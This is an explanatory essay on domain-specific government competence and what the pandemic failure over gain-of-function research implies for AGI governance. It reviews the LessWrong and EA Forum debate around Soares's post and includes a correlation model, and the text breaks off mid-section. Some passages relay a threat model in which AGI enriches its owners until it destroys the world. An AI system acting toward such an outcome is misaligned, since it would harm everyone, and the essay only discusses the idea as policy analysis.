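# Can a government handle one hard risk well while failing at another? Domain-specific competence and AI governance

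## What does it mean for a government to be competent at handling a risk?

No government protects people equally well against every hazard, whether floods, unsafe medicines, epidemics or aircraft crashes. After the COVID-19 pandemic, people began asking whether a government's performance against other hazards predicts how well it would handle artificial intelligence. Some AI safety researchers reasoned that governments that had not restricted gain-of-function research (here, experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful) would not handle advanced AI sensibly either. They were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The main reply is that a government can fail at one problem and still succeed at a harder one.

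A hypothetical country has a flood agency that measures the rivers, maintains the levees and evacuates towns in time. Nobody drowned in the worst storm for fifty years. The country's drug regulator approved a heart medicine, received reports of liver failure from hospitals for four years, and withdrew the medicine only after a newspaper printed the number of deaths. The country now faces a hazard that neither body has dealt with before. Someone who looks at the flood agency will expect the country to cope, while someone who looks at the drug regulator will expect it to respond badly. Which expectation is better supported depends on what the two records measure and whether they measure the same thing.

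### Many bodies under one name

A risk domain is a class of hazard with its own agencies, experts and affected interests. Flooding, medicines, aviation, pandemics and AI are separate risk domains. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin compared nine domains in the United Kingdom, including dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes, injuries on local roads and pesticide residues in food. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), they found that the British state regulated the nine in substantially different ways.

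That is less odd than it sounds, because "the government" means a set of agencies, legislatures and courts with separate staff, budgets and pressures. In the invented country, hydrologists run the flood agency, a river tax funds it, and the people who complain to it live behind levees. Physicians and statisticians run the drug regulator, and the people who complain to it mostly work for drug companies. Parliament and the courts can overrule both agencies but rarely look at either until something goes wrong. In real governments, even counting the agencies is hard. In December 2012 the Administrative Conference, a US federal body, released a sourcebook on the executive branch. It came with a warning that no authoritative list of agencies exists, according to ABA (2013), an American Bar Association publication.

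In the classic statement of this point, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) wrote that most analysts of foreign affairs explain events as if a nation were one rational person choosing means to an end. He compared them to someone who sees only the moves in a chess game and assumes there is a single player. After several games, the pattern might instead suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players with different aims bargaining over every move. Allison used all three models to explain the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, and confined his argument to foreign policy.

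The pictures lead to different forecasts for the invented country. If one mind runs everything, the drug scandal is a reason to expect the government to handle the third hazard badly. If organisations follow their own routines, the scandal is mainly evidence about the drug regulator, and how well the third hazard is handled will depend on which body is responsible for it. The bargaining picture falls between these two, because a prime minister or a finance ministry takes part in many of the bargains.

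### Four stages of handling a risk

To handle a risk competently, a government has to notice it, choose to act on it, be able to carry the action out, and get a good result. It can fail at any of these stages, so "the government failed" can describe at least four different events. Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) divided the first three stages in a similar way in *Where risk society meets the regulatory state*. They split the handling of a risk into "detector", "director" and "effector" activities, which roughly means gathering information, setting standards and changing people's behaviour.

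Governments notice risks partly through instruments and reporting rules and partly through events. A warning shot is a limited disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger to be real. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a much-discussed post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2022), made the term important in the AI debate. In the comments, another researcher, Rohin Shah, objected that the post treated a warning shot as something meant to move governments, whereas he expected it mainly to convince people that the risk was real and so prompt more safety work. On either reading, a warning shot helps at the first stage, noticing the risk, but the later stages can still go wrong.

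Choosing to act involves deciding both whether to act and how far to go. In this debate, getting this right is called a "sane response", which here means a measure that reduces a risk without imposing a burden out of proportion to it. Closing every airport for a year after one crash would fail that test, as would ignoring the crash. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) compared British regulation with what a state would do if it stepped in only where people could not cheaply inform themselves about a risk or avoid it through the market or the civil courts. Of four regimes examined (domestic radon, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues and benzene in the air), only the one for dogs fitted that standard, and it did so imperfectly. The departures included both too much regulation and too little. A response that goes beyond this standard can still be sane,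 since a society may reasonably want more than the minimum protection.

The third stage depends on state capacity, which is a state's ability to carry out its goals, as distinct from its choice of goals. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Hanson and Sigman warn that judging a state by its effects on society confuses a decision not to use power with an inability to use it. Low school enrolment, for example, might mean that the ministry cannot run schools or that the rulers never cared about schooling. Tax is another of their examples, because among states that are good at collecting it, the amount collected reflects how much the state has chosen to take.

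Hanson and Sigman draw on the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who distinguished a state's scope (the range of things it takes on) from its strength (how well it can make and enforce policy within that range). His example was the United States, with a fairly limited scope and great strength inside it. A strong state may pay very little attention to a hazard outside its scope, and an observer could easily mistake that neglect for weakness.

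Hanson and Sigman define state capacity by functions that nearly every modern state must perform: defence against external threats, internal order, basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue. They do this partly because measuring capacity sector by sector makes it easy to confuse what a state can do with what it prioritises. This makes their definition less suited to the question about floods and drugs. The sociologist Theda Skocpol's older plural term, "state capacities", fits that question better because she expected a state's abilities to be uneven from one policy area to the next.

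High capacity also doesn't mean that a government's aims are good. Dolan (2024), in *Good data on good government*, points out that a government could score highly on capacity by efficiently carrying out a programme of ethnic cleansing. A state with plenty of capacity can therefore still give an insane response to a risk. A state may also have sound priorities but lack the inspectors to act on them. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) calls a good plan executed badly a "policy accident" and a poor plan executed well a "policy mistake".

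The four-year delay at the hypothetical drug regulator could have come from any of the stages. Perhaps nobody read the hospital reports, or officials read them but feared a lawsuit from the manufacturer, or officials ordered a withdrawal and pharmacies ignored it. Or perhaps officials did everything a good regulator could, but liver failure was too common among elderly heart patients for the drug's effect to stand out. The neighbour who expects the third hazard to be handled badly has a decent case under each of the first three explanations, though for different reasons, and hardly any case under the fourth.

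### Good results, bad results and luck

Results are the most visible of the four stages but probably the least reliable guide to the others. The superpowers avoided nuclear war during the Cold War, apparently the greatest success in the history of risk management. But *Revisiting the study of policy failures* (Bovens and 't Hart, 2016) cites close studies of several crises and nuclear alerts from the period, which suggest that coincidence and level-headed people lower down the hierarchy sometimes did more to prevent disaster than sound doctrine or far-sighted leaders.

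A good decision can also have a bad result, and people find this hard to accept. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) had 692 participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The man, or in some versions his physician, decides to go ahead. If the 70 figure applies to patients who survive the operation, he can expect about 13.8 more years with it (92% of 15) and 10 without it, so the choice looks sensible before anyone knows the outcome. Participants who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read that it failed. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

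Reputation can also distort judgments of competence. Bovens and 't Hart separate a programme's measured performance from its reputation among media, voters and parliaments, and report that the two are only weakly related. During the global financial crisis, Australia subsidised home insulation as part of a A$42 billion stimulus, and four young apprentices were electrocuted within a few weeks. Four deaths across the roughly 200,000 installations of that period was better than the industry's usual safety record, but the minister lost his job and the government shut the programme down. The programme was not a clear success, since house fires had also risen markedly. By contrast, well over 90% of taxpayers in quite a few countries comply year after year, and tax offices get hardly any credit for it. Lists of famous government failures therefore partly reflect which events made good news stories.

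### What makes one risk harder than another

A result only becomes informative next to the difficulty of the task. Five sources of difficulty matter most here.

1. **The cost of acting.** Some dangerous things are cheap to give up. In the discussion under So8res's post, Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that bans come easily where nobody much wants the banned thing. One example was CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for which industry had good substitutes. That is a recollection of someone else's research, but the idea is plausible.

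2. **The strength of opposing interests.** A measure can be cheap for society as a whole and ruinous for one well-organised group. Hood and his co-authors found both public opinion and organised interests at work in their British regimes, sometimes pulling in opposite directions.

3. **The number of actors who must cooperate.** A levee on a domestic river needs one agency and some landowners. A river that rises in another country needs a treaty as well. Inside a single country the number can still be large: *Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap* (2019) describes national policies that depend on local authorities with their own political mandates, and on front-line staff whose small decisions can add up to a different policy.

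4. **The clarity of the danger.** Floodwater is visible, whereas radon is an invisible gas that causes lung cancer years later. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* listed some related factors, among them how suddenly the harm arrives and how likely it is to reach the decision-makers themselves.

5. **The chances to learn from error.** Rivers flood often and on a limited scale, so a flood agency gets practice. A hazard whose first serious accident could also be the last gives none. Practice is no guarantee of learning, either. Bovens and 't Hart recount how NASA made changes after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and how investigators concluded, after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, that the agency had learned less than it thought.

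*Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap* summarises work by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that gives some support to a list of this kind. The institute studied policy on four long-term problems: poverty in Ireland, climate change and international development in Britain, and rough sleeping in England. In all four, the costs came well before the benefits, people disputed the goals, and the causes cut across departments. The first two features correspond fairly closely to costs and opposition, and the third to the number of actors.

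The difficulty of a risk has to be judged separately from how well a government handled it. If floods are rated an easy problem because the flood agency copes well, then by the same reasoning every success would count as easy and every failure as hard, and no government could be found to have done well at something difficult. Treating every success as evidence that the problem was hard is no better. Difficulty ratings should rest on facts that an observer could have known beforehand, such as who would pay, how many parties had to agree and how often the hazard struck. Each rating should also be dated, because an agency that has worked on a problem for forty years has usually made it easier.

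Even with careful ratings, it will often be unclear which of two risks is harder to handle. Action on one may face richer opponents, while action on the other may need more countries to agree. One risk is clearly harder when it is at least as hard on all five counts and harder on at least one. Otherwise someone has to decide how much weight to give each count, and people who already disagree about AI will probably choose different weights.

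### One competence or many

Once difficulty is accounted for, the citizen and the neighbour are arguing over two hypotheses. The first is that governments have a general factor of competence, one underlying level that raises or lowers performance in every domain together. Such a factor might come from a shared treasury, shared hiring rules, and the same leaders and voters. The second is that competence is domain-specific, varying so much within one government that performance in one domain is a poor predictor of performance in another. A mixture is also possible, and perhaps more likely than either extreme. In a comment on So8res's post, LawrenceC granted that governments have a "general factor of sanity" but thought that any one government still varies tremendously from task to task.

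A government can have an uneven record even if its competence is the same in every domain. If it rates 5 on a ten-point scale in everything, it will manage risks of difficulty 3 and fail at risks of difficulty 8. Succeeding at a harder problem while failing at an easier one is stronger evidence of domain-specific competence. If floods rate 7 in difficulty and medicines rate 4, no single level of competence can explain why the invented country handles floods well and medicines badly. Luck or indifference could also explain that record. If the state never tried to police its medicines, its failure reflects its priorities, and we don't know whether it was able to police them.

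## How did failure over pandemics become an argument about AI?

The best-known version of the pessimistic argument appeared on 6 October 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Its author, Nate Soares, was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect AGI to destroy humanity unless people first solve some very hard technical problems. Some of his readers were planning their work around the hope that governments would start to act sensibly once an AI system had done something frightening. Soares thought they should rely on that hope much less.

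### The practice run

In early 2021, Soares was advising effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risks. He reasoned that COVID-19 offered a practice run for AI. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* was his later verdict on how the practice had gone.

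1. Few people have much to gain from gain-of-function research. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and Soares thought that the pressure to continue came from a handful of researchers who found the work interesting and possibly useful.
2. The warning shot could hardly have been bigger. By his count, the pandemic cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
3. People who understood the danger tried to get governments to act and achieved "approximately nothing". The world was nowhere near a ban on gain-of-function research, or any better measure that experts might prefer. Public money still went to the research, while vaccine infrastructure languished.
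4. AI is a harder problem. Companies have enormous financial reasons to press ahead, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is murkier and more abstract.
5. Governments that failed at the easier problem after such a warning will therefore probably fail at the harder one, whatever warnings AI provides.

Several readers doubted step 3. A commenter called Vaniver noted that the United States had paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014. The pause later lapsed. Others asked how hard anyone had tried. The commenter mic suspected that effective altruists had spent more hours building their movement than working for a ban. Vaniver answered that this would also be bad news, because if even such an obvious policy was not worth trying for, policy probably couldn't deliver what the much harder case of AI requires.

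On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, one reader complained that nobody in the discussion had listed any campaigns or policy papers behind the "valiant effort" Soares mentioned. Someone who had spent the pandemic in Britain came away thinking policy was easy to influence and too few people were trying. Another reader wrote that American activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform. On that timetable, early 2021 to October 2022 was too short for a fair test.

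Soares objected only to people who thought AI would need help from governments to go well and who expected a warning shot to produce that help. He accepted that someone could consistently believe that AI will go well without it.

Soares also considered two reasons for hope. The first was that governments may only need to do something small, such as not breaking up a company that is about to succeed at making AI safe. He said he didn't really understand this view. The second was that sensible advisers may have been too junior in 2021 but will have real influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this, but he wanted a reason to expect those advisers to be so much more effective in 2041.

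### The law of continued failure

At the end of the post, Soares referred readers to the "law of continued failure", a phrase from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was arguing against waiting for a clear sign that AGI was close before working on AI safety. He imagined a country that protects all its bank accounts and credit applications with plain nine-digit numbers, and a leak that exposes a hundred million of them. He predicted that the country would not fix the system even then, because a country able to respond well to the leak would not have made the mistake in the first place.

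Yudkowsky allowed an exception for institutions that already do most of the important things right and go wrong at only one or two points, which he thought a shock might well fix. He saw almost no hope for institutions that fall massively short. He supported the rule mostly with general reasoning, along with some experience of raising money for MIRI, where people who planned to donate "next year" were often still saying "next year" a year later. The word "law" overstates this evidence, because he did not count how often governments had changed course after disasters.

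Yudkowsky's rule also covers less than Soares needed. The example describes a country that repeatedly fails with passwords, but Soares reasoned from one hazard to another, which works only if the same system is in charge of both. This is partly the case, since one Congress and one president would deal with viruses and with AI. But the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, would probably have little to do with regulating AI. Someone who sees a government as many separate organisations could accept the rule, expect the research funders to go on failing, and draw no conclusion about AI.

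### Competent at X, incompetent at Y

The highest-rated comment under Soares's post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting and governance. The only viable counterargument he knew of was that a government may handle one problem well and fail at another, even when the first is harder. He wrote that governments are big, diverse and crazy, and that COVID-19 was just one example. He suggested keeping "some hope (10%?)" that people could get the government to behave sanely about AGI, especially after warning shots.

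Ten per cent is still a low estimate. Thomas Larsen gave much higher numbers, including about 80% that a warning shot would shift resources towards AI safety, but he expected the response to come mainly from AI researchers and basically agreed with Soares about governments. The commenter NickGabs gave a 20% chance to some government action aimed at the existential risk from AI, and 5–10% to action effective enough to matter, adding that this was a lot for anyone otherwise very gloomy.

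The forecaster Eli Lifland instead asked how likely warning shots are to lead to a good future if the default is doom. He put 75% on at least one warning shot occurring, 50% on safety advocates having a good plan ready, 35% on their having enough influence to carry it out, and 5% on the plan then making the difference. Multiplied together, these rough guesses come to about 0.7%. The 5% is by far the smallest, and it reflects how intractable he thought AI risk was. His doubts about influence lowered the total less.

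Kokotajlo said the counterargument would be much more convincing if people could point to governments behaving sanely on topics that seem harder than COVID-19. He tentatively suggested the Y2K bug and the ban on biological weapons, and asked for the three best examples, judged by how closely they resembled AGI risk and how competently governments had responded. LawrenceC proposed the ban on CFCs, the taboo against chemical weapons and the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought all of these might be easier.

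A commenter, Mau, disagreed about nuclear weapons. Mau argued that without outside pressure, states would have far stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone has to do gain-of-function research, so keeping the number of nuclear states low was probably the harder achievement. LawrenceC accepted the comparison but found little comfort in it about AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading and could coerce smaller states, whereas AI research is useful and very profitable. Mau replied that this concession was enough to establish Kokotajlo's point. One case of success at a harder problem and failure at an easier one shows that this can happen, though it is weak evidence of how often it does.

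Vaniver accepted Mau's logic but disagreed about probability, since failing at things that seem easy is surely evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed that it was some evidence, but thought it far too weak to show that policy probably can't deliver what AI requires. They still disagreed about how far one failure should lower expectations.

LawrenceC thought that governments had some general level of competence but varied widely from task to task, so AI could be one of the tasks they handle better. He gave several reasons why it might be. Far more effective altruists were working on AI policy than on gain-of-function research. Some of the measures they wanted resembled things governments already knew how to do, such as paying for computing power or imposing sanctions. Officials also seemed to take AI more seriously than COVID-19, partly because of competition with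 China. The commenter quanticle doubted that this last reason favored safety, because a government that sees AI as a contest may rush to build the dangerous system first.

Michael Townsend suggested studying what makes governments more or less competent in general, and using the answers to design AI policy, instead of searching for similar cases. If a government's competence in a domain is largely accidental, a hazard that resembles AI may be no better a guide to how it will handle AI than one that doesn't. Townsend's approach would be more useful to someone drafting a law than a list of precedents, but it would also take more evidence, because two or three famous cases aren't enough to identify the causes of competence.

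### Harder than anything governments have done

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic accused Soares of assuming that governments would act rationally and then declaring them hopeless when they didn't. The critic listed cases of sensible or at least strong action, including the responses to the September 11 attacks and Y2K, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

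The reply to this critic is the strongest answer on Soares's side. Its author accepted that governments sometimes do well, but explained that Soares considers AGI much harder than anything they have achieved, including everything on the critic's list. On this view, counting on a sane response requires signs that outside advisers can make at least one government perform better than any government ever has. COVID-19 mattered because it was plausibly the last comparable chance to find out whether advisers could do this, and they had not even brought the response up to the standard of Y2K. The author still thought small improvements worth pursuing, but preferred plans that would work even if governments behaved badly.

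If this is right, domain-specific competence gives little reason for optimism about AGI. Suppose a government can manage problems up to difficulty 2 in its worst domain and 7 in its best, and AGI rates 10. It will fail at AGI whichever agency takes charge. The argument therefore depends on whether 10 is the right rating for AGI.

Yudkowsky made a case for a high rating in a late 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, whose job was largely to devise plans for governing AI. Ngo had raised nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent. Yudkowsky agreed that several facts had helped: not every country can mine uranium, enrichment centrifuges remained hard to build outside developed countries, and the few great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread. But nuclear bombs, he said, "did not produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere" when somebody turned them up too high. He expected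 AGI to make its owners richer as it became more powerful, until it passed an unmarked point and destroyed the world. He also expected better software to let people build AGI with less and less hardware, so control over the hardware would weaken with time.

Ngo pointed out that nuclear power stations make money too. Yudkowsky compared them to narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task), because building more of them creates wealth without any risk of passing an unmarked point of no return. Ngo's other objection is harder to answer. He imagined Yudkowsky predicting in the 1930s that, thirty years after the first nuclear bomb, people would be able to build one in the back yard, and that governments were not competent enough to stop it. Ngo doubted he could have found a compelling counterargument at the time, yet the prediction would have been wrong.

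Yudkowsky partly accepted this and agreed that things had gone surprisingly well with nuclear weapons. He added that he was as pessimistic about very few other things as he was about AGI. In this exchange, then, he based his case more on the nature of AGI than on a low opinion of governments.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had already discussed what a ban on AI would take. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, from September 2021, sets out Ngo's thoughts, with comments by Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky thought a ban would need effort on the scale of a world war, including credible threats of force against former allies. Countries had managed to ban chemical weapons because people found them awful and nobody was earning fortunes from the equipment.

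Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban, but noted that the most advanced chips have only one supply chain, which depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Yudkowsky conceded that locking up AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. Both guessed that if ASML disappeared, the world would need between two and ten years to replace it. How hard AI is to control therefore depends partly on the state of the chip industry.

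It also depends on how much people ask of governments. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with no exceptions, on large training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models). That may well exceed anything governments have done. Someone who thinks safety tests and mandatory accident reporting would be enough is asking for something much more ordinary, so they can be more hopeful. This is the first of the hopes that Soares said he couldn't understand, and much of the disagreement about governments comes from it.

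### What the pandemic revealed about governments

In a separate LessWrong discussion, the researcher John Wentworth raised the pessimists' challenge by asking how a demonstration of AI's abilities would lead the world's governments to stop dangerous AI together, when they don't even ban gain-of-function research. Readers heavily upvoted the comment, but another participant read the whole thread and found no answer in it.

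Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, asked for a single model that would explain why governments fund gain-of-function research and also predict that they would respond helpfully to AGI. He could think of two candidates. People in and around government might work harder on AI, in which case he wanted to know why. Or results might depend on who happens to be in power, and nobody should generalise from one case. He wrote that people should then collect more cases and work out a base rate, meaning the share of comparable risks that governments have handled well.

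Byrnes's request is awkward for both sides, because neither a single failure nor a list of cases chosen for their success gives a base rate.

Jan Kulveit, another researcher in the discussion, considered the analogy with gain-of-function research weak. He argued that COVID-19 was terrible for people but mostly left states stronger relative to everyone else, so gain-of-function research may not look very frightening to a state. AI could look more frightening, so he expected governments to react to it. He thought it was unusually uncertain whether the reaction would be helpful, harmful or just random, which made it worth trying to influence.

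Kulveit also found it odd to demand an exact mechanism, because after the bombing of Japan nobody could have explained precisely how governments would avoid a nuclear war, and very clever people with explicit models got it wrong. This is a fair warning against ruling out a good outcome just because nobody can describe in advance how it would happen, but it doesn't show that a good outcome is likely.

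The commenter jacob_cannell used the same period of history to show how a strong reaction can go wrong. Scientists foresaw the atomic bomb, recruited Einstein to help them get a hearing, and persuaded Western governments that it was feasible. The governments noticed the danger and had plenty of capacity to act on it, and they chose to build the bomb as fast as they could.

Fabian Schimpf wondered whether governments had noticed a warning at all. If officials believed that the virus had passed to people from animals, he wrote, they had no reason to treat the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. In that case they might have failed to recognize the problem, and might still act well on one they did recognize. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses as well. He added that officials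 would need only a small step to get from a possible laboratory escape to a certain one, but a much larger leap to get from a misbehaving early AI system to a superintelligence beyond human control. The commenter habryka expected people to explain AI warning shots away, for instance by blaming an evil chief executive.

Yudkowsky treated the pandemic as an example of general government failure, while Ngo thought it also showed how wary people are of new technology. Ngo listed nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) as valuable technologies that strong opposition had impeded. The same wariness might one day slow AI.

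A critic objected that a society so wary of technology would surely have stopped gain-of-function research. Ngo answered that opposition to technology is not even approximately rational, so people don't reliably oppose the most dangerous things. Yudkowsky had complained that Ngo was looking for a description of a massive failure that would make the next response sound perfect. Yudkowsky had a point, because almost any event fits several descriptions, and Ngo's supports only a weak prediction. But "general government failure" is also a description chosen after the event.

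Ngo predicted that governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID-19. He considered an effort on the scale of climate policy plausible but unlikely. Soares and Ngo could both be right about the pandemic, since a government can spend heavily on fighting a virus while barely changing the rules for virus research. Even so, Ngo concluded that the measures needed for AI were too demanding to justify the optimism he had brought to the debate.

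### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Nobody can settle in advance whether governments will handle AGI well, but the debate also contains claims that evidence can test.

| Claim in dispute | What it would support | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments did almost nothing about gain-of-function research despite serious pressure. | Pessimism | The rules and funding decisions, and a record of who campaigned for what |
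| A government that handles one risk badly usually handles others badly. | Pessimism | Ratings of the same governments across many risk domains |
| Some government has handled a harder problem well while failing at an easier one. | Kokotajlo's reply | Historical cases, with difficulty judged on facts known beforehand |
| States respond more strongly to dangers that threaten the state itself. | An expectation that governments will act on AI, though not that they will act well | Past responses to military and civilian dangers, and conduct on AI so far |
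| A sane response to AGI would demand more than any government has ever achieved. | Pessimism, even if competence varies widely between domains | The profits at stake, the future of the chip supply chain, and how much restriction safety requires |

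## How much should one failure lower expectations for a different risk?

A small statistical model helps pin down the disagreement between Vaniver and Mau. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured governments on the scale it uses. The percentages below depend on the model's assumptions.

### A general level plus a domain-specific part

Suppose a government's performance in each risk domain is scored as the sum of a general level, which is the same in every domain, and a domain-specific part. The domain-specific part covers the skill of the responsible agency, the lobbies it faces and luck. The government succeeds at a problem if its score in that domain is higher than the problem's difficulty, t. LawrenceC took roughly this view in the comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*.

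Let the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one score in six is then above 1, and about one in 44 is above 2. The remaining ingredient is ρ (rho), the correlation between a government's scores in two different domains:

score = √ρ × general level + √(1 − ρ) × domain-specific part

The two parts are independent, and each also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is 0, the general level doesn't affect scores, so a score in one domain carries no information about any other. If ρ is 1, a government has the same score in every domain.

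Now suppose the government does badly in one domain, scoring −1. Lancaster University's *Conditional Distributions* gives the standard formula for what to expect in another. The expected score moves from 0 to −ρ, and the variance shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ². With ρ at 0.5, for example, the expected score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. To succeed at a problem of difficulty 1, the government has to beat its expected score by 1.5, or 1.73 standard deviations, which has a 4.2% chance of happening.

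| | Chance of success at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 50% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| After the failure, ρ = 0.2 | 42% | 11% | 1.2% |
| After the failure, ρ = 0.5 | 28% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| After the failure, ρ = 0.8 | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

Vaniver was right about the direction, since any positive ρ means that a failure in one domain should lower expectations for others, but the size of the effect depends on ρ. At t = 1, the same failure removes less than a third of the original chance of success in another domain if ρ is 0.2, and more than 99% of it if ρ is 0.8. Soares wrote that he would love to test his opponents' hopes about senior advisers "as decisively" as the pandemic had tested whether governments respond to warning shots, but one failure is that decisive about AI only if ρ is high.

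The score of −1 is also an assumption. In practice people see only a success or a failure, and a failure is stronger evidence of a low score when the task was easier. A government that fails at a task of difficulty −1, which five governments in six would manage, has an expected score of about −1.5. One that fails at a task of difficulty 1 has an expected score of only about −0.3, because most governments would have failed too.

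This matters for the pandemic because we could reason from more than one failure. LawrenceC thought that banning gain-of-function research should be about as hard as banning chemical weapons, but guessed that a sane overall response to COVID-19 was harder because governments had to get many things right. If so, the lack of a ban is the more informative failure.

### One side is arguing about ρ and the other about t

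Kokotajlo replied that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, in other words that ρ is low. At t = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the chance of success after the failure is 11%, close to his "some hope (10%?)". He didn't derive his number this way, and many other combinations of t and ρ give the same result.

Soares's side answers that AGI is harder than anything governments have ever achieved, which is a claim about t. If t is 2, the chance of success was only 2.3% before considering the pandemic, and it stays at 2.3% even if ρ is 0. Taking "harder than anything" literally may call for a higher t, and at t = 3 the starting chance is about 0.1%. The commenter who defended Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum seems to have reasoned this way, calling the case for expecting little from governments "overdetermined" and doubting that it needed more data.

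So each side can be right on its own question without refuting the other. Strong evidence that competence varies between domains would keep a 15.9% chance from falling to 4.2%, but it couldn't raise a 2.3% chance to 15.9%. Evidence about the difficulty of AGI could do that, and so could settling for a more modest measure. With ρ at 0.5, a government that had a 50% chance of passing some ordinary safety rule still has a 28% chance after the failure.

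The percentages at t = 2 and above are the least reliable. They depend on how often extreme scores occur, and extreme scores are very rare under a bell curve. If governments occasionally do far better than their record suggests, the true chances could be several times higher.

### Why a mixed record can still be bad news

Real governments have long records, so suppose we know ten past outcomes in ten other domains, some good and some bad, with an average score of 0. With ρ at 0.5, the expected score in a new domain is still 0, but the chance of success falls from 15.9% to 8.8% at t = 1 and from 2.3% to 0.3% at t = 2.

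An exceptional score can come from a high general level, from exceptional skill or luck in the one domain, or from some of both. Ten outcomes averaging 0 make a high general level very unlikely, so an exceptional score in a new domain becomes less likely. A disaster also becomes less likely, because a very low general level is just as improbable. The variance of the forecast drops from 1 to about 0.55, of which 0.5 is domain-specific and about 0.05 is remaining uncertainty about the general level. A list of average or decent performances is therefore a weak response to the pandemic example when the new problem needs an outstanding effort, since a government that usually performs adequately is unlikely to produce one.

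A long record also makes each new failure matter less. For someone who already knows the ten outcomes, an eleventh with a score of −1 lowers the chance at t = 1 from 8.8% to about 7%. For someone who started with no information, the same score lowered it from 15.9% to 4.2%. So Kokotajlo's remark that COVID-19 was "just one example" is fair if his audience had already formed a view of governments from many other cases, as most adults have.

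### What a reversal proves

Kokotajlo asked for examples of governments succeeding at problems harder than the pandemic. Any such success, set beside the failure over the pandemic, would be a reversal, meaning that the harder problem was handled better than the easier one. How much a reversal proves depends on which theory it is meant to refute.

On the strictest theory, a government has only a general level of competence, and luck plays no part. Psychologists call the resulting pattern a Guttman scale. On a test that fits it, for example, every pupil who can do long division can also add. *Investigating psychometric properties and dimensional structure of an educational environment measure (DREEM)* points out that the model behind the scale does not allow for chance. A single genuine case of a government handling a harder risk but failing at an easier one would therefore refute the theory.

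Hardly anyone in the debate holds such a strict view. If luck also affects results, reversals happen even when the general level matters a great deal. For one problem of difficulty 0 and another of difficulty 1, the chance that a government fails at the easier one and succeeds at the harder one is 7.9% if its scores are unrelated, 6% if ρ is 0.2, 3.1% if ρ is 0.5 and 0.6% if ρ is 0.8. Someone who checked one such pair in each of 190 governments would expect about eleven reversals if ρ is 0.2, six if it is 0.5 and one if it is 0.8. Finding one famous reversal somewhere in the world is therefore unsurprising at any of these values.

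The frequency of reversals is what matters. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* describes a measure of this that questionnaire designers use, called Loevinger's H. They divide the number of reversals, which they call Guttman errors, by the number expected by chance, and subtract the result from 1. H is therefore 1 if there are no reversals and 0 if there are as many as chance would produce. For the pair of problems above, H would be about 0.24 when ρ is 0.2, 0.61 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.93 when ρ is 0.8.

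Reversals are common even in well-established tests. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series* reports 2,021 of them in a set of answers to part of the Standard Progressive Matrices, a widely used reasoning test. By that paper's rule of thumb, items need an H of at least 0.3 to form a usable scale and at least 0.5 to form a strong one. A world with ρ at 0.2 would miss the 0.3 minimum, so a ranking of governments from sane to insane would be little help in predicting how one would handle a particular risk.

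### The wrong correlation for a well-known government

So far ρ has described a government drawn at random from all the world's governments. But someone asking about the United States already knows a lot about its government's general level of competence. It can collect taxes, run a space programme and deliver the post. A failure over virus research will hardly change their estimate of that level.

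Suppose we know that a government's general level is one standard deviation above average, and that ρ across the world is 0.5. The government's chance of success at t = 1 is then about 34%. If it scores −1 on pandemics, its chance in another domain is still about 34%, because the low score must have come from the part specific to pandemics, and the model so far assumes that domain-specific parts are independent.

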